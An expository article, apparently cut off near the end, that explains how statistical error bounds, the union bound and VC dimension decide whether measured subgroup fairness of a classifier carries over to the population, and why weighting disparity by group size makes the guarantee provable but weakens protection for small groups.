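# Does measured subgroup fairness carry over from a sample to the population? Generalisation guarantees and the role of group-size weighting

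## What is being estimated, and why are small groups the hard case?

A classifier is a rule that uses facts about a person to make one of two decisions, such as granting or refusing a loan, or marking a defendant high-risk or low-risk. Researchers in algorithmic fairness study whether such a rule treats groups of people alike. Most do this by comparing a statistical rate across groups, such as the share of applicants the classifier accepts. Protected attributes, which are traits such as race, sex, age, disability or marital status, define the groups.

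An auditor has data on a limited number of people, perhaps a few thousand, and wants to make a claim about everyone the classifier will ever judge. People usually report fairness metrics as single numbers, but as *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out, those numbers are noisy estimates from finite samples. The noise hardly matters for large groups, but for small groups it can exceed any unfairness the auditor is trying to detect.

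### People, samples and rates

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018). Each person has protected attributes x, other attributes x′, and a true label y, which is 0 or 1. The label is what the classifier is meant to predict, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. The classifier D takes x and x′ and returns 1 (a positive decision) or 0. A positive decision can be bad for the person, as in the courtroom example, where it means high-risk. The auditor needs only x, y and the decision, and may not know that x′ exists. For example, x′ could be consumer data that a credit-scoring company bought.

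The population is a probability distribution over such people, and the sample consists of m independent draws from it (i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed"). Everything below assumes this, and also that the people the classifier is later applied to come from the same distribution. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a language model trained on The Wall Street Journal, whose accuracy can change dramatically when it is applied to Twitter. In fairness work, these assumptions are weakest for disadvantaged groups, where they matter most, because those groups tend to be underrepresented in data (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024, *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*). The formulas in this area cannot correct for a sample that systematically missed people.

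The two main rates are the rate of positive decisions, which statistical parity requires to be equal across groups, and the false positive rate, which is the share of people with true label 0 who receive a positive decision. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) audits the false positive rate of COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants for their risk of reoffending, using data on 6,781 people that the news organisation ProPublica obtained in 2016. A false positive there is someone whom COMPAS marked high-risk but who had not reoffended two years later.

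### Why checking one attribute at a time fails

Kearns and colleagues give a toy population in which race (black or white) and gender (male or female) are independent and evenly split. Their classifier accepts black men and white women and nobody else. These are its acceptance rates:

| | Men | Women | Men and women together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
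| Black and white together | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A classifier can accept 50% of men and 50% of women, and 50% of black people and 50% of white people, while rejecting every black woman and every white man. An auditor who compares acceptance rates only by gender or only by race will find no disparity. If the true labels are coin flips unrelated to race and gender, each group's false positive rate equals its acceptance rate. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, and they found similar but less extreme violations when they applied standard learning methods to real data.

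The natural fix is to check the intersections too, but their number grows quickly. With d binary attributes there are 2^d intersections, which is four for two attributes, 1,024 for ten and more than a million for twenty. If a group may also leave an attribute open ("women", of any race), each attribute has three settings instead of two, and ten attributes give 59,049 groups. These groups overlap, since a black woman belongs to "women", to "black people" and to "black women".

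Real attributes are rarely binary. Himmelreich and colleagues give the example of a European audit that might face three binary attributes, a three-valued gender attribute, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities, which combine into 2,592 groups even before age is included. If 10,000 people were spread evenly over those groups, each group would have fewer than four. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) concludes that an auditor cannot simply treat every intersection as a new protected attribute and apply the old single-attribute methods, because there are too many intersections and too few people in each.

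From here on, a group is any set of people defined by a function g of the protected attributes, with g(x) = 1 for members and g(x) = 0 for everyone else.

### A group's rate has the group's own count underneath

The estimated acceptance rate for a group g is a fraction:

(number of sampled members of g whom the classifier accepts) / (number of sampled members of g)

The denominator, n_g, is the number of sampled members in the group, which may be a tiny part of the sample size m. A group with one sampled member has an estimated rate of either 0 or 1, whatever its true rate is and however large the rest of the sample is.

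Hoeffding's inequality shows how fast this problem fades as n_g grows. Take n independent quantities that lie between 0 and 1 and share the same mean p, and let p̂ be their average. Then for any ε > 0,

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

The probability of a bad miss falls exponentially in n. Call the right-hand side δ, the permitted probability of failure, and solve for either of the other two quantities, as Seldin does:

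ε = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )  and  n = ln(2/δ) / 2ε².

Decisions are 0 or 1, so the inequality applies. Given which sampled people belong to g, the decisions about them are independent draws from that group, so n in the inequality is n_g. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.69. For a sample of 10,000, the margins are as follows.

| Group count | Share of the sample | Margin of error at 95% confidence |
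|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100% | ±0.014 |
| 5,000 | 50% | ±0.019 |
| 1,000 | 10% | ±0.043 |
| 100 | 1% | ±0.136 |
| 20 | 0.2% | ±0.304 |

So if the classifier accepted 40 of the 100 sampled members of a group, the group's true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 54%. To reduce the margin to ±0.05, the auditor needs about 738 members. For a group that makes up 1% of the population, that means sampling about 73,800 people. Halving the margin to ±0.025 quadruples the required sample to almost 300,000.

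Hoeffding's inequality gives wide intervals because it holds for every n and every true rate. The familiar interval based on the normal curve is narrower, about ±0.098 for 100 people and a rate near one half, but it fails for small groups. If the classifier accepted none of a group's eight sampled members, the estimated standard error would be zero, and the interval would have zero width, implying certainty about the group's true rate from only eight people. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) identifies this collapse as a reason not to rely on such statistics for sparse groups. Tests designed for very small counts exist, but they do not remove the uncertainty that comes from sampling so few people.

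The same paper defines the resolution limit as the point at which statistical uncertainty exceeds the disparity being measured. By the Hoeffding formula, that uncertainty exceeds a true gap of ten percentage points for any group with fewer than about 185 sampled members.

Noise also biases measured disparity upwards, because disparity is an absolute difference and chance departures in either direction count as unfairness. If a classifier accepts exactly half of every group in the population, a group of 100 in a sample of 10,000 will still show an average gap of about 0.04 from the overall rate. An auditor who ranks groups by measured disparity will therefore tend to find small groups at the top, even if there is no disparity in the population.

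False positive rates are harder to estimate than acceptance rates because only members with true label 0 count. If 40 of a group's 100 sampled members have label 0, the margin is ±0.215, compared with ±0.136 for the acceptance rate of all 100. If the group is 1% of the population and 40% of its members have label 0, a margin of ±0.05 requires a sample of about 184,500 people. Collecting labels also takes money or time. Each label in the COMPAS data took two years to observe. Cherian and Candès search that data for groups whose false positive rate exceeds the average by more than five percentage points. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating one group's rate to within five points requires 738 people with label 0, which is over a tenth of everyone in the data set.

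### Looking at many groups, or choosing one afterwards

The margins in the table hold for one group that the auditor named before seeing the data. They do not survive a search.

Ten binary attributes define 1,024 intersectional groups. Suppose a sample of 10,240 people has exactly ten in each group, and a classifier accepts or rejects each person by tossing a fair coin. Every group then has a population acceptance rate of 50%, so the classifier is perfectly fair by this measure. The chance that it accepts all ten sampled members of a given group is 1 in 1,024, and the chance that it rejects all ten is the same. The auditor should therefore expect about one group in which everybody was accepted and about one in which nobody was. If the auditor picks out the group with no acceptances and applies the single-group formula with n = 10, the margin is ±0.43. The resulting interval, from 0 to 0.43,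 excludes the true rate of 0.5, so the audit wrongly reports severe discrimination.

For any group named in advance, the formula fails at most 5% of the time. But the COMPAS audit covered 58 groups, and if each interval failed independently 5% of the time, the chance of at least one failure would be about 95%. Real groups overlap and their errors are not independent, so this figure is only a guide. Cherian and Candès treat some disparity as inevitable once an audit covers many groups, and they think the useful question is where the severe disparities are.

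Seldin explains the failure for prediction rules, and the same explanation applies to groups. If a rule is fixed beforehand, the sampled people are interchangeable with future ones, since any future person could just as well have been in the sample. This is no longer true once someone has used the sample to choose the rule. Seldin compares this to giving each of a set of archers one trial shot and sending the one with the best shot to a competition. If enough of the archers are poor, one of them will probably hit the bull's-eye by luck. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) makes the same point about Hoeffding's inequality, which guarantees only that misleading data sets are rare for each fixed function. Different functions have different misleading data sets, so a search for the worst-looking group tends to end at a group for which the data in hand are misleading.

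The extreme case is the group of everyone the classifier got wrong. Suppose the protected attributes are so detailed that no two sampled people share the same values. Then some function g selects exactly the sampled people whom the classifier misjudged. Among those with true label 0, the false positive rate is 100%. Such a group exists for any classifier that makes mistakes, however evenly it spreads them. But because g only lists past errors, when applied to new people it will select hardly anyone, or people on whom the classifier does no worse than usual. Kearns and colleagues call this "overfitting" a fairness constraint, by analogy with a model that memorises its training data. They criticise an earlier method by Zhang and Neill for this reason, since it searches all possible subgroups.

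For an audit to be sound, the auditor therefore has to choose the groups before looking at the data and widen the error margins to account for the number of groups.

### The union bound

For a finite collection the payment is easy to work out. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. This is the union bound, and it needs no independence, so overlapping groups do no harm. With two groups, an auditor who wants both intervals to be right with 95% confidence can allow each a 2.5% chance of failure. With k groups each gets δ/k, and the margin for a group with count n_g becomes

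ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / 2n_g ).

The margin grows slowly with the number of groups, because that number enters the formula through a logarithm. With the 1,024 groups from the earlier example, the margin for a group of 100 rises from ±0.136 to ±0.230, and a margin of ±0.05 requires about 2,124 members instead of 738. A thousand times as many groups therefore requires less than three times as much data per group. For the ten people whom the coin rejected, the margin is now ±0.73. The interval covers 0.5 again, which removes the false discovery, but it is too wide for us to learn anything about those ten people.

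The auditor need not split the failure budget evenly. Seldin shows that any split works, provided it does not depend on the sample. If one group of special concern gets half of the 5% and the other 1,023 groups share the rest, then for a count of 100, that group's margin shrinks from ±0.230 to ±0.148, while the others' grows only to ±0.238. This is worthwhile for a handful of groups picked on historical or legal grounds, but it cannot be done for every group.

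With 2^d groups, ln k is d times ln 2, so the extra data needed grows in proportion to the number of attributes, even though the number of groups grows exponentially. Kearns and colleagues therefore say that estimating 2^d expectations is not a large statistical obstacle, because a data set of order d/ε² is enough. But those expectations are averages over the whole sample, whereas a rate within a group is estimated from only its n_g members, and each added attribute reduces n_g.

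### Infinitely many groups: VC dimension and uniform convergence

Many natural collections of groups are infinite. For example, "people older than t" is a different group for every value of t. In their experiments, Kearns and colleagues use linear threshold groups over 18 protected attributes. A person belongs to such a group if the weighted sum of their attributes exceeds a cut-off. There are infinitely many possible weights and cut-offs, so k is infinite and the union bound as it stands gives no useful guarantee.

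The problem is manageable because most of these groups are indistinguishable in a finite sample. If the sample contains m people of different ages, "older than t" splits them in only m + 1 ways, from everybody to nobody, however many values t can take. Two cut-offs that produce the same split have the same measured rates, so the data cannot influence the choice between them, and that choice introduces no bias. So the number of distinct splits matters, not the number of possible cut-offs.

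The VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension measures how fast that number can grow. A class of yes/no functions shatters a set of points if it can label them in every possible way, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it can shatter. An age cut-off of the form "older than t" can include or exclude any one person, but it cannot include a 30-year-old and exclude a 60-year-old, so the VC dimension of age cut-offs is 1. Age brackets ("between a and b") can shatter a set of two people of different ages, but not three, because a bracket that includes a 20-year-old and a 60-year-old must also include a 40-year-old. Their VC dimension is therefore 2. The VC dimension of linear thresholds is the number of attributes plus one, or 19 in the experiments of Kearns and colleagues.

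A class of VC dimension d can split m people in at most m^d + 1 ways, compared with 2^m for unrestricted groups. The m^d + 1 limit grows slowly enough for a union bound over splits to work. The proof uses a hypothetical second sample of the same size in place of the infinite population and compares the two samples, so the union bound only has to cover splits of 2m people.

Uniform convergence means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every estimate in the family is within ε of its true value at the same time. The guarantee therefore still covers whichever estimate the auditor picks after a search. *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration* (2020) quotes the standard theorem that this requires a sample size of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε², which no method of proof can improve on in general.

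A small example is the share of the population who are both older than t and accepted by a fixed classifier. With a sample of 10,000 people, d = 1 and 95% confidence, Seldin's version of the bound guarantees that the true share exceeds the measured one by no more than about 0.104 for every t simultaneously. For a single t named in advance, the limit is 0.012. Part of the difference comes from allowing t to be chosen freely, but a good part comes from looseness in the formula, which has to hold for every class of that dimension and every population.

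If the VC dimension is infinite, no such guarantee is possible. Seldin proves that for any sample size, there are situations in which the largest gap between true and measured error averages at least 0.25. A collection of every possible group defined on finely detailed attributes has infinite VC dimension, and it includes the group of everyone the classifier got wrong.

A low VC dimension does not guarantee accurate rates within groups. Some age cut-off always admits only the oldest person in the sample. That group's measured acceptance rate is 0 or 1, so it can be far from the truth however large m is, even though the class of age cut-offs has VC dimension 1. Uniform convergence holds for averages over the whole sample, such as the share who are older than t and accepted, but not automatically for rates whose denominator is n_g. Cherian and Candès likewise write that, over a rich collection,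 the estimated disparity does not converge uniformly to the true one because it diverges for small groups.

### The definition of γ-subgroup fairness

The condition that Kearns and colleagues impose therefore involves two numbers for each group. For statistical parity they are

- the group size α(g) = P(g(x) = 1), the share of the population that belongs to g;
- the disparity β(g) = |P(D = 1) − P(D = 1 | g(x) = 1)|, the absolute difference between the overall acceptance rate and the group's.

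A classifier satisfies γ-subgroup fairness with respect to a collection of groups G if

α(g)·β(g) ≤ γ for every g in G.

The product α(g)β(g) is the weighted disparity. For false positive rates the form is the same, but α(g) = P(g(x) = 1, y = 0) is the share of the whole population that is in g and has true label 0, and β(g) is the gap between the group's false positive rate and the overall one. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* still starts from both versions in 2026.

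In the toy population, black women have α = 0.25. The classifier accepts none of them but half of the population overall, so β = 0.5 and the weighted disparity is 0.125. The classifier therefore passes at γ = 0.15 and fails at γ = 0.10. Women as a single group have α = 0.5 and β = 0, so their weighted disparity is zero and the one-attribute audit detected no disparity. If the labels are coin flips, black women still have β = 0.5 in the false positive version, but their α is only 0.125, which halves the weighted disparity to 0.0625. A given γ is therefore a looser standard for false positives than for acceptance rates, and using the same threshold for both requires some thought.

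The collection G is part of the fairness definition. If G contains only the groups defined by single attributes, the gerrymandered classifier is fair for every γ, including zero. It fails the definition once G also includes the four intersections.

All these quantities are defined on the population, but the auditor can compute only their sample versions, which replace α(g) with n_g/m and true rates with measured ones. Suppose a sample of 400 from the toy population contains 90 black women, and the classifier accepts 52% of the whole sample. The measured weighted disparity for black women is then 0.225 × 0.52 = 0.117, while the true value is 0.125. The proof for weighted disparity has to show that such errors stay small for every group in G at once, including groups with hardly any members in the sample.

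## Why does multiplying by group size make the guarantee provable?

One person can greatly change a small group's measured acceptance rate but can barely change its weighted disparity. Suppose a group has one member in a sample of 10,000. If the classifier accepted that person instead of rejecting them, the group's measured acceptance rate would rise from 0 to 1, but the share of the sample who are both in the group and accepted would rise only from 0 to 0.0001. Weighted disparity depends on that share, which is why Kearns and colleagues could prove that one sample measures it accurately for every group at once.

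### The two theorems

Let H be a class of classifiers and G a collection of groups, with VC dimensions d_H and d_G. A hat marks a quantity measured in the sample, so α̂(g)β̂(g) is the measured weighted disparity and α(g)β(g) the true one. Theorem 2.11 of Kearns and colleagues concerns acceptance rates. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier h in H and every group g in G satisfy

|α̂(g)β̂(g) − α(g)β(g)| ≤ Õ( √( ((d_H + d_G)·log m + log(1/δ)) / m ) ).

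Õ omits a constant and logarithmic factors. Because the bound covers all pairs of h and g at once, it still holds if someone trains h on the sample and then searches the same sample for the group that h treats worst. Group size does not appear on the right-hand side. A sample of order (d_H + d_G)/ε² is enough, up to logarithmic factors, to measure every weighted disparity to within ε. If an auditor examines a single classifier trained on other data, H has one member and d_H is zero.

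Theorem 2.12 is the same bound for false positive rates. The printed version uses the population distribution in both terms, so they cancel and the left-hand side is always zero. This is evidently a misprint. One term should come from the sample, as in Theorem 2.11, and the paper gives a single proof for both theorems.

### The stated reason for the weight

Kearns and colleagues give a statistical reason for weighting by group size. Their definition allows a group's rate to differ slightly from the overall rate, and it allows an auditor to ignore a group if the group or its complement makes up only a small fraction of the population. They call both allowances "necessary from a statistical estimation perspective" and control them with a single parameter, γ. In the false positive version, the auditor may ignore groups that have few members with true label 0.

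Some allowance for small groups is unavoidable, but it need not involve multiplying disparity by group size. A definition could instead exempt every group below a fixed size and hold the rest to one common limit on disparity. The advantage of multiplying is that it makes the proof short.

### The small denominator cancels

Write P(g) for the share of the population in group g, P(h) for the share whom the classifier accepts, and P(h, g) for the share who are both accepted and in the group. A group's size times its acceptance rate is P(h, g). In the sample, the same multiplication is

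(n_g / m) × (accepted members / n_g) = accepted members / m.

Multiplying by group size cancels the group count n_g and leaves an average over all m people of a quantity that is 1 for an accepted member of the group and 0 for everyone else. For one classifier and one group, both chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies with the full sample size m. With 10,000 people, the margin is ±0.014 at 95% confidence, regardless of how many of them belong to the group.

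### Counting the combinations of classifier and group

For the theorem, this accuracy must hold for all classifiers and groups at once. The conjunction of h and g is the yes/no function that says whether a person is both accepted by h and a member of g. Uniform convergence therefore applies if the class of all such conjunctions has finite VC dimension. Kearns and colleagues bound that dimension by counting labelings.

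Take any s people. A conjunction labels a person 1 only if both h and g do. So once we know how h labels the s people and how g labels them, we know how the conjunction labels them. The number of labelings that conjunctions can produce is therefore at most the number that H can produce times the number that G can produce. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class of VC dimension d can label s people in at most about s^d ways, so the conjunctions manage at most about s^(d_H + d_G). If they shatter the s people, they must produce all 2^s labelings, which requires

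2^s ≤ C·s^(d_H + d_G)

for some constant C. An exponential outgrows any fixed power, so this is impossible once s is much larger than d_H + d_G.

Suppose, for example, that the classifiers accept everyone with an income above some cut-off and the groups are "older than t". Both classes have VC dimension 1, and each can label s people in at most s + 1 ways, so their conjunctions can produce at most (s + 1)² labelings. For five people that is 36, more than the 32 that shattering requires, but for six it is 49, fewer than the required 64. The VC dimension of the conjunctions is therefore at most 5. The true value is 2, so this bound is loose, but the counting method works for any two classes.

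Kearns and colleagues allow for a logarithmic factor at this step, but it is unnecessary. Using the same count, van der Vaart and Wellner (2009) obtain explicit constants in *A note on bounds for VC dimensions*. For two classes, they show that the VC dimension of the conjunctions is at most about 4.7(d_H + d_G).

The standard uniform convergence theorem then guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every measured P̂(h, g) is within ε of the true P(h, g), where ε has the same form as the square root in Theorem 2.11.

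### The step missing from the appendix

The proof in the paper's appendix ends here. But so far it has only bounded the error in a group's size times its acceptance rate, whereas weighted disparity also involves the overall acceptance rate. Multiplying out the definition fills the gap:

α(g)β(g) = P(g)·|P(h) − P(h | g)| = |P(g)P(h) − P(h, g)|.

*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* uses this identity as a step in another proof and calls the quantity an "independence gap". If group membership and acceptance were independent, the share of people who are both members and accepted would be P(g)P(h). The actual share is P(h, g), and weighted disparity is the absolute difference between them. This equals the absolute covariance of two yes/no variables, membership and acceptance.

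All three probabilities are plain averages over the whole sample. Suppose each measured value is within ε of the true one. Then the error in the product is

|P̂(g)P̂(h) − P(g)P(h)| ≤ P̂(g)·|P̂(h) − P(h)| + P(h)·|P̂(g) − P(g)| ≤ 2ε,

because no probability exceeds 1. The error in P(h, g) adds at most another ε, and taking absolute values cannot make two numbers further apart. The measured weighted disparity is therefore within 3ε of the true one.

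We also need the estimates of P(h) and P(g) to be accurate for every h and g. If we add to H the classifier that accepts everyone, and to G the group of all people, then h alone and g alone are also conjunctions, so the earlier bound covers them. Each addition raises a VC dimension by at most one. The constant hidden by Õ absorbs the factor of three, which completes the proof of Theorem 2.11.

The factor of three is the worst case of 1 + P̂(g) + P(h). For a group with 1% of the sample and a classifier that accepts half the population, the error is at most 1.51ε.

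The identity also implies that a group and its complement always have the same weighted disparity, which is why Kearns and colleagues mention the complement in their remark. In the toy population, black women have a weighted disparity of 0.125. Everybody else makes up 75% of the population and has an acceptance rate of two thirds, one sixth above the overall rate, so their weighted disparity is 0.75 × 1/6, which is also 0.125. Because a group's own members count towards the overall rate, its disparity can be at most 1 − α(g), and its weighted disparity can be at most α(g)(1 − α(g)). This bound never exceeds 0.25 and is equally small for groups with 1% and 99% of the population.

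*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* uses the identity to rewrite weighted disparity as

α(g)β(g) = P(accepted) × P(rejected) × |P(g | accepted) − P(g | rejected)|.

This version compares the group's share of those accepted with its share of those rejected. In the toy population, Black women make up none of the accepted and half of the rejected, which gives ½ × ½ × ½ = 0.125 again. The denominators are now the number of people accepted and the number rejected, which are both usually large even when the group is small.

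### False positive rates

For false positive rates, α(g) is P(g, y = 0), and multiplying out as before gives

α(g)β(g) = |P(g, y = 0)·P(h | y = 0) − P(h, g, y = 0)|.

The group's own denominator cancels again, but the overall false positive rate P(h | y = 0) still has a denominator, the number of people with label 0. If label 0 is rare, the sample estimate of that rate may be badly wrong. Kearns and colleagues call the proof identical to the one for acceptance rates, because a false positive rate is an acceptance rate among people with label 0. Taken literally, that argument would replace the sample size m with the number of sampled people who have label 0.

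The weight prevents this loss as well, because the members of g with label 0 cannot outnumber all the people with label 0. In symbols, α(g) ≤ P(y = 0). Let q = P(y = 0) and r = P(h | y = 0), and suppose the sample measures q, α(g), P(h, y = 0) and P(h, g, y = 0) each to within ε. Split the error in the product into two parts:

α̂r̂ − αr = α̂(r̂ − r) + r(α̂ − α).

The second part is at most ε. The absolute value of the first part is at most |q̂r̂ − q̂r|, because α̂ ≤ q̂. The measured share of people who are false positives, q̂r̂, is within ε of the true share, qr. Since q̂ is within ε of q, q̂r is also within ε of qr. The first part is therefore at most 2ε. Together with the error in P(h, g, y = 0), the total is at most 4ε, however rare label 0 is.

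### Randomised classifiers

The training algorithm of Kearns and colleagues returns a probability distribution over classifiers. To judge a person, the user applies one classifier drawn at random from that distribution. Even two classifiers can be mixed in infinitely many proportions, but the bound extends to all of these mixtures without further proof.

Without the absolute value, the gap is P(g)P(h) − P(h, g). The term P(g) does not depend on the classifier, and a mixture's values of P(h) and P(h, g) are the averages of its members' values, so the mixture's signed gap is the average of its members' signed gaps. If every member's measured signed gap is within 3ε of its true value, the mixture's is too. The same argument gives 4ε for false positives, because P(g, y = 0) and P(y = 0) do not depend on the classifier either.

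The sign of each gap matters because opposite gaps can cancel when classifiers are mixed. Suppose a coin toss decides between the toy classifier and its mirror image, which accepts only black women and white men. The signed gap for black women is +0.125 under the first and −0.125 under the second, so it averages to zero. Each classifier alone fails at γ = 0.10, but the mixture gives everyone the same chance of acceptance.

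This argument assumes the auditor knows each person's probability of acceptance. If the auditor sees only one random decision per person and the mixture was fixed in advance, that decision is part of the sampled record, so the bound for a single fixed classifier applies.

### What the bound gives for 1,024 groups

Consider one fixed classifier and the 1,024 intersections of ten binary attributes, with a sample of 10,000 people and δ = 0.05. The collection is finite, so the union bound is enough and VC dimension is not needed. The proof uses 1,024 group sizes, 1,024 joint shares P(h, g) and one overall acceptance rate. These are 2,049 averages over the same 10,000 people. If each gets an equal part of the permitted failure probability,

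ε = √( ln(2 × 2,049 / 0.05) / (2 × 10,000) ) ≈ 0.024,

and 3ε is about 0.07. With 95% confidence, all 1,024 measured weighted disparities are within about 0.07 of their true values. If the largest measured value is 0.02, the auditor can conclude that the classifier satisfies γ-subgroup fairness in the population for γ = 0.10.

For false positives, 4ε is about 0.095, which is very cautious when label 0 is rare. As *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* notes, the false positive version of weighted disparity equals P(y = 0) times the acceptance version computed only on people with label 0. If 500 of the 10,000 people have label 0, the error among those 500 can be as large as 0.32, but multiplying by 0.05 reduces it to 0.016. The error in the share of people with label 0 adds about 0.006, for a total of about 0.022. The estimate is closer in absolute terms mainly because the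 quantity being estimated is smaller.

The next table shows how the error grows with the number of attributes. Its last column gives the sample size an auditor would need to estimate every group's acceptance rate, without weighting, to the same numerical accuracy. This assumes the best case, in which the sample divides equally among the groups.

| Binary attributes | Intersections | Error in weighted disparity with 10,000 people | People needed for unweighted rates |
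|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.049 | 1,800 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.059 | 32,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.071 | 1.1 million |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.091 | 1.1 billion |

Going from a thousand groups to a million raises the weighted error by less than a third. Every weighted disparity is an average over the same 10,000 people, so adding groups only splits the failure probability further, and the error depends on that probability through a logarithm. For unweighted rates, each group needs roughly a thousand members, and the total grows in proportion to the number of groups. However, for a small group, knowing the weighted disparity to within 0.07 is much less informative than knowing the acceptance rate to within 0.07.

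The constants can be improved. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, study the largest difference, over all groups, between a group's share of one population and its share of another. With p binary attributes, some of which a group may leave open, there are up to 3^p groups. They prove that with probability at least 1 − 2δ the true maximum exceeds the measured one by no more than

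4·√( (2p + log(2/δ)) / 2N ),

where N is the size of the smaller of the two samples. The two populations can be the people a classifier accepts and the people it rejects, which connects this result to weighted disparity. For ten attributes and 10,000 people, half of them accepted, the formula gives about 0.20 at 95% confidence. Multiplying by P(accepted) × P(rejected), which is at most a quarter, shows that the largest true weighted disparity exceeds the largest measured one by at most about 0.05. This covers 59,049 groups, and it is tighter than the 3ε bound for 1,024.

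The numbers are far worse for infinite classes. In the experiments of Kearns and colleagues, the groups are defined by linear thresholds and have VC dimension 19, and the classifiers are linear thresholds over 122 attributes and have VC dimension 123. Their data set has 1,994 records, each describing a US community. Even without the hidden constant, the square root in the theorem is about 0.74, whereas no weighted disparity can exceed 0.25 and those on their trade-off curve between error and unfairness reach only 0.025. Reducing the square root to 0.01 would take about 24 million records. Kearns and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the 1,994 records as the entire population, because they are mainly interested in computation.

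### Uniform convergence without the weight

There is a uniform guarantee for unweighted rates, but its error depends on how many members of each group are in the sample. Tosh and Hsu proved it in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning* (2021). *Shaky Prepend* (Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan, 2026) gives a form in which, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average loss of every classifier on every group is within 9·√(D/n_g) of its true value, where n_g is the number of sampled members of group g. The loss can be any score between 0 and 1. If it is the decision itself, its average is the acceptance rate. D depends on the logarithm of the number of ways the classifiers and groups can label a sample. For one fixed classifier, 1,024 groups and 95% confidence, D is about 21, so the bound exceeds 1, and is therefore useless, for any group with fewer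 than about 1,700 sampled members.

Zhang and colleagues still use the weight in their own learning algorithm. The algorithm searches for a group on which some alternative rule beats the current predictor, multiplies the difference in loss by the group's share of the sample, and compares the result with a threshold.

No better proof could remove the dependence on n_g. *An adaptive nearest neighbor rule for classification* (2019) includes an example much like the earlier coin-toss classifier, but with as many equally likely groups as there are people in the sample. However large the sample is, there is a constant chance that some group's measured rate is 1 while its true rate is one half. That group contains only a tiny fraction of the sample, so the error multiplied by that fraction shrinks towards zero as the sample grows.

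## What does the weighted guarantee promise to a small group?

The members of a group care about its disparity, and a bound on weighted disparity limits this only indirectly. To recover the disparity, divide by the group's size. If the measured weighted disparity is at most γ and the estimation error is at most ε, then the true weighted disparity is at most γ + ε, so

β(g) ≤ (γ + ε) / α(g).

*Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (2026) makes the same division to turn size-weighted error bounds into error rates within each group.

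The table shows the resulting limits for γ = 0.02. The middle column is for a sample so large that ε is negligible. The last column uses ε = 0.07, the error from the earlier example with 10,000 people and 1,024 groups.

| Group size | Largest disparity allowed, negligible error | Largest disparity allowed, error of 0.07 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| 25% | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| 10% | 0.20 | no constraint |
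| 5% | 0.40 | no constraint |
| 2% | no constraint | no constraint |
| 1% | no constraint | no constraint |

"No constraint" means that the formula gives a limit at least as large as 1 − α, which no group's disparity can exceed. The average intersection of ten binary attributes contains about 0.1% of the population, and for a group of that size the formula gives a limit of 20.

The guarantee can also offer no protection to groups much larger than 2%. If a classifier rejects every member of a group, the group's disparity equals the overall acceptance rate. A lender that accepts 10% of all applicants could therefore reject everyone in a group that makes up a fifth of the population and still pass, because the weighted disparity would be 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. For false positive rates, α(g) counts only members with true label 0. If 2% of the population has label 0, no group's α can exceed 0.02, so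 every classifier passes.

The division also requires the group's true share of the population, which the sample may overstate. In the example with 10,000 people, a group that makes up 5% of the sample might make up only 2.6% of the population. Its limit would then be 0.77 rather than 0.40, even if the weighted disparity were known exactly. A census figure for the group's size would remove this problem.

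### Three quantities to trade off

Suppose an auditor wants to guarantee a disparity of at most b in every group of size at least α₀. Then γ + ε must be at most α₀b. Even if every measured disparity is zero, so that γ can be zero, ε must not exceed α₀b. The theorem of Kearns and colleagues needs a sample of order d/ε², where d is the combined VC dimension of the classifiers and the groups. Substituting α₀b for ε gives

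m of order d / (α₀²b²).

For α₀ = 0.01 and b = 0.05, ε can be at most 0.0005, and the sample must contain about 4,000,000 × d people, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For one fixed classifier and groups of VC dimension 19, that is 76 million people. Halving either the size of the smallest protected group or the tolerated disparity quadruples the required sample size.

These numbers are suspiciously large. By the union bound, about 2,124 sampled members per group are enough to estimate the acceptance rates of 1,024 groups to within 0.05. A sample of about 212,000 people should contain that many members of a 1% group. The proof for weighted disparity requires 204 million people for the same 1,024 groups, so most of that requirement must be an artefact of the proof.

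### Rare membership means low variance

The waste comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of the averaged quantity and so gives the same margin for groups of every size. But the average of a quantity that is zero for 99% of people varies much less from sample to sample than that margin allows.

To use this, define a number Y for each person. For someone outside the group, Y is 0. For a member, Y is the decision (1 or 0) minus the overall acceptance rate P(h). The population average of Y is P(h, g) − P(g)P(h), and its absolute value is the weighted disparity. Since Y never exceeds 1 in absolute value and differs from 0 only for members,

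Var(Y) ≤ E[Y²] ≤ α(g).

*A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (Sun, Chzhen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same step to bound a learned predictor's error on each group. The quantity being averaged is zero outside the group, so its variances over n people sum to at most n times the group's share.

Bernstein's inequality takes the variance into account. With L = ln(2/δ), it implies that the average of Y over m people is within

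√(2αL/m) + 2L/(3m)

of its true value with probability at least 1 − δ. For a 1% group in a sample of 10,000, the margin at 95% confidence is ±0.003, compared with ±0.014 from Hoeffding's inequality. Dividing by 0.01 gives a margin on the disparity of ±0.30 instead of ±1.36.

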